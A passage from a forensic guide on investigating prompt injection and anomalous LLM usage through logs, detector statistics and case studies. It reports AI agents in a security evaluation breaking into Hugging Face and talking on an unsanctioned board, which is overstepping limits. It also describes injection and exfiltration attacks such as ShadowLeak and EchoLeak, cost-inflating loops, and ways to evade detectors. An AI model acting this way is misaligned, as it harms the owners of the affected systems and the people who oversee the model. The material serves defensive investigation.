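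2. Work out how far each of the nine figures is from the median, ignoring direction. The median of those distances is 40,000, and statisticians call it the median absolute deviation.
3. Calculate the robust score: 0.6745 × (value − median) / median absolute deviation. Here it is 0.6745 × (900,000 − 400,000) / 40,000, or about 8.4.

The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. A common cut-off is 3.5, which this application would reach at about 608,000 text tokens.

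Medians are useful here because one unusual hour hardly affects them. If a batch job had used 4 million text tokens instead of 480,000 on one of the nine Tuesdays, the robust score would still be 8.4. A score based on the mean and standard deviation would fall to about 0.1, and the reviewer would overlook the rise.

A score of 8.4 means that usage in that hour was unusual, but it does not show that an attack was the cause. A popular job advert that closed the night before could produce the same score. Usage rarely follows a bell curve, so the score does not convert into a probability.

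The formula fails for a service identity that makes exactly the same number of requests every hour, because its median absolute deviation is zero. The team needs a fixed limit instead. Baselines also go out of date. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the average sequence grew from under 2,000 text tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025. Recent weeks make a better baseline unless the attacker was already active in them, so it is worth making a second comparison with a period before the earliest suspicious event.

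### Why most alarms are false

Most usage alerts are false alarms because attacks are rare, and injection detectors have the same problem. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) maintains that it still holds.

Suppose an application handles 200,000 sessions a day, 10 of them malicious. A test catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The team then checks the flagged sessions for a second, independent signal, which appears in 80% of malicious sessions and 2% of harmless ones.

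| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 199,990 | 0.005% |
| Flagged by the test | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, with the second signal | About 7 | About 20 | 26% |

The test flags about 1,009 sessions, which is too many for most teams to read in a day. Adding the second signal reduces that to 27 but misses about two real attacks that the test alone would catch.

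This only works if the two signals are independent, meaning that a harmless session flagged by the test is no more likely than any other harmless session to have the second signal. A high text token count and a high cost would fail this condition, because a long harmless session has both. In the worst case, the second check would remove none of the 1,000 false alarms, leaving them alongside seven or eight real attacks.

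A good second signal therefore comes from a different kind of record, such as a first read of a secret or an email to an unfamiliar address. *AgentShield* (2026) proposes decoys, which are fake tools and credentials that no legitimate task needs. They caught 90.7–100% of successful attacks on commercial models and raised no false alarms in 485 normal-use tests with GPT-4o-mini. With so few tests, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.79%, or about 1,580 false alarms in 200,000 sessions. But if decoy alerts are independent of the first test, requiring both signals would leave at most about eight of the first test's 1,000 false alarms.

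Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the base-rate problem for detectors that read an agent's tool calls. In the eleven published evaluations they checked, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than a real application is likely to see. They calculated the share of alarms that would be real as:

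p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

One detector caught 77% of attacks but also flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, or about twelve false alarms for each real one. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

The same detector also flagged far more of the harmless sessions that resembled attacks (39%) than of the ordinary ones (12%). At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

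### Attacks and their innocent look-alikes

An unusual hour is easier to explain when the total token count is split into active users, requests per user and text tokens per request. A product launch mainly raises the number of users, retries raise the requests per user, and sending more context raises the text tokens per request. Each common attack has an innocent cause that changes similar figures.

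| Attack | Innocent look-alike | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Automated probing | A program that retries failed requests | Retries repeat the same text after an error, while probing usually varies the wording |
| Resold access | A product launch | A launch spreads the rise over many known accounts, while resale concentrates it on one key or role |
| Bulk extraction | Longer context after a release | A release affects most users at once, while extraction usually involves a few accounts and many different documents |
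| Induced loop | A runaway agent | An induced loop starts after the agent reads text that encourages another call |

#### Probing and resold access

An attacker can stay below any usage limit by spreading out the attempts. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a campaign with only two attempts per agent, so each agent's usage looks normal. Combining the agents' records can reveal the campaign through shared network addresses, timing and techniques.

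When access is resold, many strangers use one credential. The invocation log may contain requests on unrelated subjects, in several languages and at all hours, often to expensive models, which is how the LLMjacking bills grew so large. A rise caused by a product launch should have a known start date, and the requests should be about the new product.

#### Bulk extraction

Counting distinct documents is a better way to detect copying than counting retrievals. An employee who asks about the same ten files all day may cause hundreds of retrievals, but someone copying a knowledge base has to keep retrieving new files. Hourly baselines can miss slow copying. An intruder who copies 50 documents a day would have 3,000 after two months without any hour looking unusual, so the team should also check monthly totals.

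#### Loops and runaway agents

Loops become expensive quickly because many applications resend the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the provider charges for earlier tool outputs again. Zhang and colleagues give the total input over N calls as N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T, where P is the length of the first prompt and T is the average length of a tool's output. With a first prompt of 2,000 text tokens and outputs of 1,000, ten calls use 65,000 text tokens and twenty use 230,000. Input grows in the same way during long, harmless tasks.

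Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in which someone controls the output of a tool that the organisation already uses. The tool might return a plausible page padded with extra text and an instruction to request the next page. Across 243 runs, one session's total input reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, more than 100 times the $0.025 maximum for harmless sessions. Most companies would not notice $3.40 in a monthly bill, so these loops of repeated requests are easier to find by measuring each session's usage.

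Users may have no reason to complain about these attacks. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times with a malicious tool server designed to let the agent complete its task. *SkillBloat* (2026) tampered with "skills", packages of instructions that coding agents load. The altered skills increased text token use 5 to 10 times on average, and the tasks still appeared to finish. The cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

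*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to an AI agent, says that wrong settings, attacks and abnormal model behaviour can all cause a surge in usage. An agent may process large files repeatedly if nobody has set a limit, or reload its settings, memory and conversation history each time. To find the cause, the reviewer should read the last tool output before the agent began looping. If that output includes a request to fetch the next page, this does not prove an attack, since many honest services split their results into pages. The reviewer should check whether the later pages contained anything useful and ask the service's owner whether the output is genuine.

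### How well software finds unusual agent behaviour

Researchers have tested anomaly detectors on agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) and *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) cover the detection of faults. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) and *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) cover the detection of attacks.

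Several studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Data | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Over 4,000 runs of a stock-market assistant, about 60% with faults | Classifiers using 16 features, including text tokens, delays and tool counts | 98% accuracy, or 96% when trained only on normal runs |
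| Ma and colleagues | 17,180 agent actions, 20% of them wrong | 25 detection methods | Best AUROC of 0.88 with labelled errors, 0.70 when trained only on normal actions and 0.60 with no examples |
| Zavrak | 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions | The same type of classifier with and without the text of tool calls | AUROC of 0.64 without the text and 0.92 with it |
| Del Rosario | 15 harmless and 15 malicious traces | A small language model trained on security examples | Caught 9 malicious traces and flagged 10 harmless ones as malicious |

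The accuracy that Pathak and colleagues report is less impressive than it looks, because they labelled a run as faulty if it called any agent or tool more than once. Their detectors could therefore often identify faulty runs from the number of steps and tools. They mostly missed short runs in which the agent chose the wrong tool but every measurement stayed normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes a similar point about omissions, which barely change a run's structure.

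Zavrak's result matters most for a review of usage because the weaker classifier used only tool names, response lengths and a hash of each tool's arguments, which is close to what a team has when it does not store prompts. The version with the text caught 77% of attacks but flagged 11% of harmless sessions. Zavrak also found that the version without the text scored 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, because it learned which tools went with which task. A team testing a detector on familiar tasks could be misled in the same way.

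Changes to an application can make a detector unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools a detector knew, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on one set of agent runs did no better than chance on another. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, did much better on the second set, with an AUROC of 0.93. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 10% of its alarms would point to real attacks with an open Llama model, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

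Ordinary work can resemble an attack. When a job queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, Del Rosario's model wrongly classified it as data theft. It also classified a routine check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust resources. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. Thirty traces are too few to measure the model's error rate precisely.

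A language model can also sort the alerts from other detectors. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on simulated company activity that included a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. The model was good at dismissing false alarms, but it often dismissed real attacks too, so a person should check the alerts it dismisses.

### Why a single injection may not change the volume

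An injection that succeeds on its first attempt may add very little text. Suppose scoring one CV normally takes 3,000 text tokens, and hidden text in the CV makes the recruiting agent send one unwanted email. The hidden text and the tool call might add 200 text tokens, and sending the conversation back to the model adds about 3,000 more. In an hour that would otherwise have used 400,000 text tokens, the robust score would be about 0.05. If the injection only inflates the candidate's score, the extra use is even smaller. AWS's worked example of an attack also has small text-token counts.

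*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Paul, 2026) found a similarly small difference across 12,536 synthetic agent runs. Harmless runs averaged 5.44 steps and attacked runs 5.93. A simple detector using features such as the number of steps and the presence of outside recipients caught 88% of attacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end of the run. It caught only 8.2% of attacks in which the agent took one or two hostile steps and then returned to its task, a slightly lower rate than the 10.5% of harmless runs it flagged.

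Attackers can also influence the measurements. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the hostile text in each attacked run, and one detector then caught 3% of attacks, down from 77%. The detector had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. The researchers did not test whether the longer injections would still work.

Unusual actions are a better sign of a brief attack than high usage. In Pinjari and Paul's data, the agent sent something to a recipient outside the user's organisation and contacts in 54% of attacked runs and 10% of harmless runs. But a fifth of attacked runs had no outside recipient, outside web address or suspicious keyword, so a reviewer could find them only by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request.

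## How can separate records be joined into one account of what happened?

Investigators start with one suspicious event and add another record only when something specific links the two. Sorting every log by time is quicker, but it puts unrelated events next to each other, so coincidences look like causes.

### Aligning the clocks

Logs may record time differently. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, CloudTrail records the time each request finished, in UTC, using the clock of the machine that served it. An application might instead record local time, or the time it sent the request. In July, a London server that logs local time would appear to be an hour ahead of CloudTrail. If the application logs when it sends requests, a tool call that took nine seconds could have entries nine seconds apart even if both clocks were accurate.

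To measure the difference between the two logs' clocks, the reviewer can compare the times of a few requests that appear in both. Requests from before and after the incident are best because they show whether a clock is drifting. Keeping the original times and putting the corrected ones in a separate column lets someone else check the correction.

CloudTrail records times in whole seconds, so they can't show the order of two events within the same second. AWS also warns that CloudTrail's files don't list events in order. Some entries arrive late, with an "addendum" field that gives the reason, such as a delivery delay or a service outage, so the team should repeat its searches before finishing the account.

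### Working outwards from the suspicious event

1. Collect every entry with the same trace identifier as the suspicious event. Read backwards to find what the model read, and forwards to find what the application did. Use request IDs to add entries from services that don't record the trace identifier.
2. Add other requests from the same session, meaning the same conversation or sign-in. An earlier message may have put the hostile text in front of the model.
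3. Search for everything else the same identity did, in every region and service.
4. Search for the same network address under other identities, in case an intruder switched credentials.
5. Look at events that are close in time but share none of these links.

The evidence gets weaker with each step. Many users can share one service identity, and a whole office can share one address. Matching times are the weakest evidence. If an assistant makes 600 tool calls an hour at random moments, a window of two seconds either side of any event will contain at least one call about 49% of the time (1 − e^(−4/6)) by chance. If two entries have only their time in common, the reviewer should describe the link as possible in the written account and give the reason.

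The identifiers that link records from the same session depend on the product. AWS, for example, runs a server that connects agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. AWS's sample log entry for a tool call on this server includes a session ID and a copy of the request. If the user signed in through OAuth, a standard way of granting an application access, later API calls also carry an identifier for that sign-in session. Tool names can differ between logs: a tool that the agent's software lists as "aws___retrieve_skill" appears in CloudTrail as "retrieve_skill", so an exact search there for the longer name finds nothing.

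The relevant records may also come from another agent or another company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, notes that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. In a case like that, the text that prompted an agent's action may be in another agent's output, under a different trace identifier.

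### Was it a person, a service or a model?

CloudTrail describes the caller in a part of each entry called userIdentity. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines its fields.

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| type | The kind of identity, such as IAMUser (a named account), AssumedRole (temporary credentials for a role) or AWSService (an account belonging to an AWS service) |
| sessionIssuer | The role or user that the temporary credentials came from |
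| sourceIdentity | The original user behind a role, if an administrator has set AWS up to collect this |
| onBehalfOf | The user for whom someone made the call, if that user signed in through IAM Identity Center |
| invokedBy | The AWS service that made the request; absent if no service did |
| inScopeOf | The resource involved, such as the Lambda function that received the credentials |

AssumedRole is the hardest type to interpret, because an employee, an application, an agent and an intruder can all use the same role. If sourceIdentity is present, the reviewer may be able to use it to identify the person. Otherwise the reviewer has to rely on the session name, the client software, the IP address and the application's own log.

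The invokedBy field shows whether an AWS service made a request or someone made it directly. In AWS's example, an agent's tool starts a data-processing job through SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, and the field contains the name of the service. The field doesn't show why a request was made, so a hijacked agent on a managed service would produce the same value as one working normally. An ordinary application that calls Bedrock from its own code would leave the field out, so it helps to compare a suspicious call with the application's normal calls. If the normal calls always have the field and the suspicious one lacks it, someone may have copied the credentials.

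Logs may not distinguish a model's actions from those of the person it acts for. Coding assistants on a developer's computer usually run with the developer's credentials, so CloudTrail attributes their actions to the developer. AWS says its managed MCP servers add labels to agents' requests and that callers can't forge these labels. An organisation that runs its own MCP server has to add equivalent labels in the server's code. Commands that an agent runs directly in a shell get neither kind of label.

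Those labels are meant for permission rules, so they may be missing from the log. CloudTrail keeps such details only in certain data stores, and only if the customer chose to include them. A harmless test call will show what the organisation's own logs contain. If the labels are missing, the reviewer can match the audit entry to the agent's tool log, or ask the developer what the assistant was doing at the time.

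Names are unreliable because attackers choose them to mislead. AWS has seen intruders create an ordinary user named "root" and a role that imitated AWSServiceRoleForSupport by replacing the lowercase l in "Role" with a capital I. Others named a user HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS, the phrase CloudTrail substitutes when someone mistypes a user name at sign-in. Reviewers can identify the false root user by the type field. In the other cases, unique identifiers are safer than names.

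### AWS's case: credentials from a web server

In a 2026 guide to CloudTrail investigations, AWS works through what it describes as a real-world scenario in which an incident began as several apparently unrelated alerts.

The first suspicious event came at 15:53:49 UTC on 22 September 2025. Someone using a role named webdev tried to create a user called "adm1n", with the digit 1 instead of the letter i. AWS denied the CreateUser call, which went to its Virginia region. The session name was the identifier of a cloud server that ran a web application, but the client was AWS's command-line tool on a Windows computer.

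At 15:59:29, someone used the same role to sign in to the AWS console from a web browser. The entry records a successful sign-in without a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

Eighty minutes later, at 17:20:00, the same role listed the available models in the Ohio region, where it had not appeared before. The sessionCredentialFromConsole field links this request to the earlier console sign-in. At 17:25:48 the role called Amazon's Nova Pro model, using 944 input and 126 output text tokens.

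AWS uses the role, the source address and the way the server had issued the credentials to link the events. It concludes that the intruder used server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider make a web application send requests from its own server. The application requested credentials from the server's metadata service and returned them to the intruder.

The order of events is strong evidence against prompt injection. The intruder made the only model call last, 92 minutes after misusing the server's credentials. The customer also confirmed that the web application had no business reason to use Bedrock, so there is no sign of an LLM application that a prompt injection could have targeted.

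The evidence for the web flaw is less direct. AWS points to the field ec2RoleDelivery, where a value of 1.0 means that the credentials came from an older version of the metadata service that answers any plain request, but the server's legitimate calls would have the same value. To complete the chain, investigators would need a web server entry showing that a visitor's request made the application contact 169.254.169.254, the metadata service's address. AWS tells responders to find the feature that made the request (often one that fetches links, creates previews or renders PDFs) and to compare CloudTrail with the application and network logs.

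The invocation log could add the text of the intruder's prompts and the model's responses. Without it, the team can tell from the token counts that the exchange was short, but not whether anyone put company data into the prompt.

### A constructed case: instructions in a supplier's document

This invented example shows the contrast. A buyer asks a purchasing assistant to summarise the delivery terms in a supplier's document. The assistant can search company files, read some secrets and send web requests.

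| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:41:07 | Invocation log | The buyer asks for a summary of the delivery terms |
| 09:41:08 | Retrieval log | The application fetches the supplier's document |
| 09:41:11 | Tool log and audit log | The model requests the finance system's password, and GetSecretValue fails with AccessDenied |
| 09:41:15 | Tool log and file-access log | A search for "bank details" opens four files about other suppliers |
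| 09:41:21 | Tool log and proxy log | The application sends 38 KB to a web address it has never contacted |

The invocation, retrieval and tool entries share one trace identifier, and a saved request ID links the tool log to the audit entry. The reviewer matches the proxy entry by destination, size and time. This match is weaker than a shared identifier but still convincing, because the tool log contains the same new address.

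Unlike in AWS's case, a model call comes before every suspicious action. All the requests come from the application's usual server and service identity, with no sign-in or change of region. The denial protects the password, but the four file reads succeed.

### Testing each explanation

Several explanations can fit the same records, so one that fits may still be wrong. For each explanation, the reviewer should look for a record that would rule it out.

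| Explanation | AWS's case | Constructed case | Record that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Good fit: someone used a web server's role from a Windows computer | Poor fit: every call came from the application's server | A tool log entry with a matching request ID for every suspicious API call |
| Indirect injection | Poor fit: no model call came before the first denied request | Good fit: the actions followed the document and had nothing to do with the task | The full prompt, if no retrieved text asks for these actions |
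| Direct injection by the user | Poor fit: no conversation is linked to the events | Poor fit: the buyer asked only for a summary | The user's complete messages |
| Harmless text that the model mistook for an instruction | Poor fit: no model chose the first actions | Possible | A passage, hidden from human readers, that contains the new web address |
| Maintenance or an approved test | Poor fit: the user name was deceptive | Possible | A complete test and change schedule with nothing for that account and time |
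| Software fault | Poor fit: a fault doesn't sign in through a browser | Possible | Runs of the same software version on other suppliers' documents without these actions |

Another possible explanation for AWS's case is that the web server also ran an agent that could fetch web pages, and hostile text led that agent to request the credentials. CloudTrail's later entries would look the same. A software inventory of the server that listed no agent would rule this out. If there was an agent, its tool log for the minutes before 15:53:49 could show whether it requested the credentials.

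The constructed case could also be two incidents. Hostile text might have triggered the file search while an intruder separately used copied credentials. To check, the reviewer lists all the service identity's API calls that day and crosses off those that match an entry in the tool log. Any remaining calls need a separate explanation.

### Finding the responsible passage

The simplest method is to trace unusual values in the tool calls back to their source. In the constructed case, the reviewer searches the buyer's message, the system prompt and the supplier's document for the name of the secret, the phrase "bank details" and the new web address. If the web address appears only in the document, it probably came from there.

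*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a similar method to check actions before an agent takes them. An AI reviewer receives the user's request, the proposed action, and an excerpt from the tool output that supplied each value. Its instructions include a warning that agents sometimes follow a command they have read but wrongly attribute the value to the user. An investigator should therefore check the user's message rather than the agent's account of it.

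Finding the source of a value does not prove that the action was unauthorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying an account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool. The tool's output determines where the money goes, but the user chose Alice, so the payment is legitimate. The payment would be unauthorised if the output led the agent to pay someone else.

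The researchers built 24 such cases and measured how much each action depended on outside text, which some guardrails use to detect attacks. Moving a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A reviewer who finds that a passage influenced an action therefore still needs to check whether the user wanted the result.

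#### PromptLocate

Searching for values fails if the attacker encoded them or if the document is long and full of instructions. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, describe software that finds an injected prompt inside a longer text. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the text into segments, placing a boundary where the meaning of one word differs sharply from the next.
2. It finds the segments that contain instructions. A detector checks the first part of the text, then a longer or shorter part, until the software has found the earliest segment that makes the detector raise an alarm. The software removes that segment and repeats the search.
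3. It finds any data that the attacker added for the instructions to work on. A small language model estimates whether including a segment makes the following text less likely, which suggests that the segment doesn't belong there.

Checking segments together matters because one may look harmless on its own. DataSentinel, a leading detector, rarely misclassified complete texts but missed 81% of contaminated segments when given them one at a time.

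The researchers also ran a forensic test with 30 products from a collection of Amazon reviews. Each product had seven genuine reviews and three malicious ones, which together contained one injected prompt. The attacker wanted an AI-written summary to say "poor quality". An attack called Combined Attack succeeded for 30.0% of products, and another called NeuralExec succeeded for 56.7%. The task was then to identify the malicious reviews, so that the shop could trace the accounts that posted them.

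| Method | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged (Combined / NeuralExec) | Malicious reviews missed (Combined / NeuralExec) |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel on each review | 60% / 19% | 69% / 82% |
| DataSentinel retrained on segments, on each review | 44% / 68% | 32% / 64% |
| PromptLocate | 1% / 0% | 2% / 4% |

These are very good results, but the test covered only 30 products and one injected prompt. PromptLocate recovered 73% of the injected words on tasks for agents in a simulated Slack workspace, although removing the text it found still stopped most of the attacks.

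To show that an injected passage worked, the reviewer has to locate it and then find the attacker's intended result in the recorded response or tool calls.

PromptLocate can be used only after someone has detected the contaminated text. *PIShield* (2025) describes the same requirement for other tools that trace an output to its source, such as TracLLM. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that PromptLocate may fail if the attacker adds misleading content instead of instructions. For example, invented achievements in a CV could raise a candidate's score even though the CV contains no instructions.

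Language models cannot yet reliably identify the responsible step from the whole record. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of this task, was about 14%. An attacker may have written some of the log text, so any language model that summarises logs should run in isolation, and a person should check its conclusions against the original entries.

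### Why replaying the prompt is weak evidence

When a reviewer finds a suspicious passage, sending the same prompt to the model again once proves little, because the same injection may work in one run and fail in the next. If the injection works with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the reviewer needs nine runs when p is 30% and 149 when p is 2%.

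Replaying a logged request may not reproduce the model's original output, even with deliberate randomness turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that model APIs still give varying answers at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses the likeliest next token. Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change how numbers are rounded. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent the same request to one large model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can also change the answer, because a tiny difference early in a response can lead to a different chain of reasoning. CoSAI therefore considers it essential to preserve the model's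 raw output.

Repeated runs are more informative if the reviewer changes only one thing. Shah's software keeps the steps before a chosen point as recorded, has the model decide again from there, and repeats this many times to see how often the bad outcome follows. An agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. For example, it may read an injection, decide to issue a refund, and only then call the refund tool. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real attacks is unknown.

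For the constructed case, the reviewer could run the prompt 20 times with the suspicious passage and 20 times without it. Suppose the assistant tries to contact the new address in six runs with the passage and none without it. If the passage made no difference, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time. The result would show that the passage can cause the behaviour, but not that it did so during the incident. The runs need simulated tools, because real ones could open the files and send the data again.

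The restored system also has to match the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with simulated agent tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, which would add more variation. Before removing any passage, a reviewer should replay the unedited record and measure how often it reproduces the logged actions.

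## What does it mean if the logs show nothing?

If a reviewer searches every available log and finds nothing suspicious, there may have been no attack. It could also be that the logs never recorded the event, that the record expired or someone altered it, or that the action looked normal. The reviewer has to judge how likely those explanations are before telling anyone that there was no attack.

### Events missing from the log

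A log can be on and still leave out the event that matters. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file's name appearing in Microsoft 365's audit log. Korman explained in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance.

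Accounts differ slightly on what was missing. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* describes an empty log entry. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log contained an event for the conversation, but the event omitted the file's name. Either way, a search for a confidential file by name would have found nothing. SharePoint's file-access events would not have helped, because Microsoft deliberately records Copilot reading a file as a Copilot interaction and not as the user opening it.

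Microsoft rated the fault "important" and completed a fix on 17 August 2025. It told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. When Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix, the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had reported direct harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because a customer would have needed the missing file names to discover any harm.

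The conversation is the best evidence for filling this gap. Microsoft stores compliance copies of Copilot interactions in users' mailboxes and also makes interactions available through an API. If a saved response contains figures from a salary file, Copilot must have obtained them somewhere, even if the audit log lists no source. Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can, so the user's permissions at the time narrow down the possible sources.

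Logs can also omit changes to settings. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a fault in Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. In late August and September 2025, someone with editing rights could remove an agent's sign-in requirement, turn off its conversation log, share the agent or publish a new version without creating the audit events Microsoft had documented. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by early October, but in later tests, events for the sign-in and conversation-log changes appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

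Datadog suggests searching the affected weeks for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and related API calls. These can show who was using the tool, but not which settings they changed. Comparing the live agent with an approved copy may reveal the change.

OpenAI had a similar failure when its audit log omitted some changes to API keys, service accounts, projects, users and rate limits. It warned affected customers that their logs might be incomplete for investigations. After fixing the fault, it began monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. Customers can check their own logs for the same drops. If a type of event that normally appears every day is missing for a week, the log may be at fault.

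Any team can use Datadog's method for testing coverage, which is to make a harmless change, wait 24 hours for late entries, then search the logs for the change. A successful test shows only that logging works now. To check the period of the incident, the reviewer can look for a legitimate action from that time, such as a release that an engineer remembers making. If the log is missing that release, it could also be missing a malicious one, so finding none is very weak evidence that none happened.

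### Events on the provider's servers

Some events never pass through the customer's network. In a 2025 proof of concept called ShadowLeak, researchers at the security company Radware targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers information for a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and asked for research on the day's emails. The agent followed hidden instructions in one email and sent an employee's name and address to an outside website.

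The agent made that web request from OpenAI's cloud. Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains that a company's web gateway, its monitoring software on the user's computer and its browser policies could not see the data leave. ChatGPT displayed nothing unusual to the user either. Even complete firewall logs would have contained no trace of the transfer.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reported the fix.

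The provider's record of the web addresses the agent opened would be the most direct evidence. The customer may still have the hostile email, and the reviewer should read its underlying HTML because tiny or white text is invisible in the normal view. A mailbox access log is less useful because it might just show ChatGPT reading the emails, which the user had asked it to do.

The team should request the provider's records early. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that when an autonomous system enters someone else's systems, the party that caused the harm may hold the record that settles what happened, and may not review it unless asked. The request should give the account, the time range and any suspicious address, and ask the provider to preserve the records while it searches.

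Planted secrets can expose a leak even if the provider has no useful log. In November 2026 the security company Dragos said it had sent about two million prompts, each with its own fake secrets, and that attackers had used some of the secrets. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the thefts occurred at three providers, sometimes despite a setting that asks the provider to keep no data. Because each secret was in only one prompt, its use showed which prompt someone had read. An unused secret proves much less, since a thief may have read it without trying it.

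### Expired and altered records

Microsoft's investigation of the hacking group Storm-0558 shows what happens when records expire. The China-based group obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens and read customers' email. No language model was involved. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the key to an April 2021 crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory. It says staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the group later took over an engineer's account.

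Microsoft had no logs that specifically showed the theft, because of its retention policies. It called the crash dump "the most probable mechanism", but in March 2024 it corrected the account to say that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure system and that the group had reached the key through the engineer's account.

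The record of the theft was gone, but the forged tokens proved that the group had the key. Later effects can also provide evidence of a prompt injection when logs are missing. An email sent because of the injection could still be in the recipient's mailbox, even if the company has deleted the prompts. Backups, central log stores and copies of an agent's memory are also worth checking.

Intruders sometimes delete the records of their activity. In August 2025, Google described a group that exported large amounts of data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The group deleted its query jobs, the entries for the searches it had run, so someone who checked only the job list might have concluded that there had been no export. Separate logs survived, and Google told organisations to review them for evidence that the group had taken data.

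A second record in a different system is the best protection if logs are deleted or an intruder turns off logging. CloudTrail customers can also turn on a validation feature that produces signed hashes of the log files. They can use the hashes to detect missing or altered files, but not to restore the contents.

### Actions that look normal

A complete log can still look clean if the attack used only ordinary features. One example is EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. A user asked Copilot a normal work question, and Copilot retrieved an attacker's email along with internal files. Its answer included an image link whose address contained confidential data. The user's program automatically tried to load the image, as it would any other, and sent the data with the request.

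The request first went to a Microsoft Teams address that Copilot's security policy allowed, and Microsoft's service then contacted the attacker's server. A firewall log that listed only domain names would have shown traffic to Microsoft. The user would have seen an answer that did not mention the email and contained what looked like a broken image. The email had also got past Microsoft's injection filter, so a search for detected injections might have found nothing.

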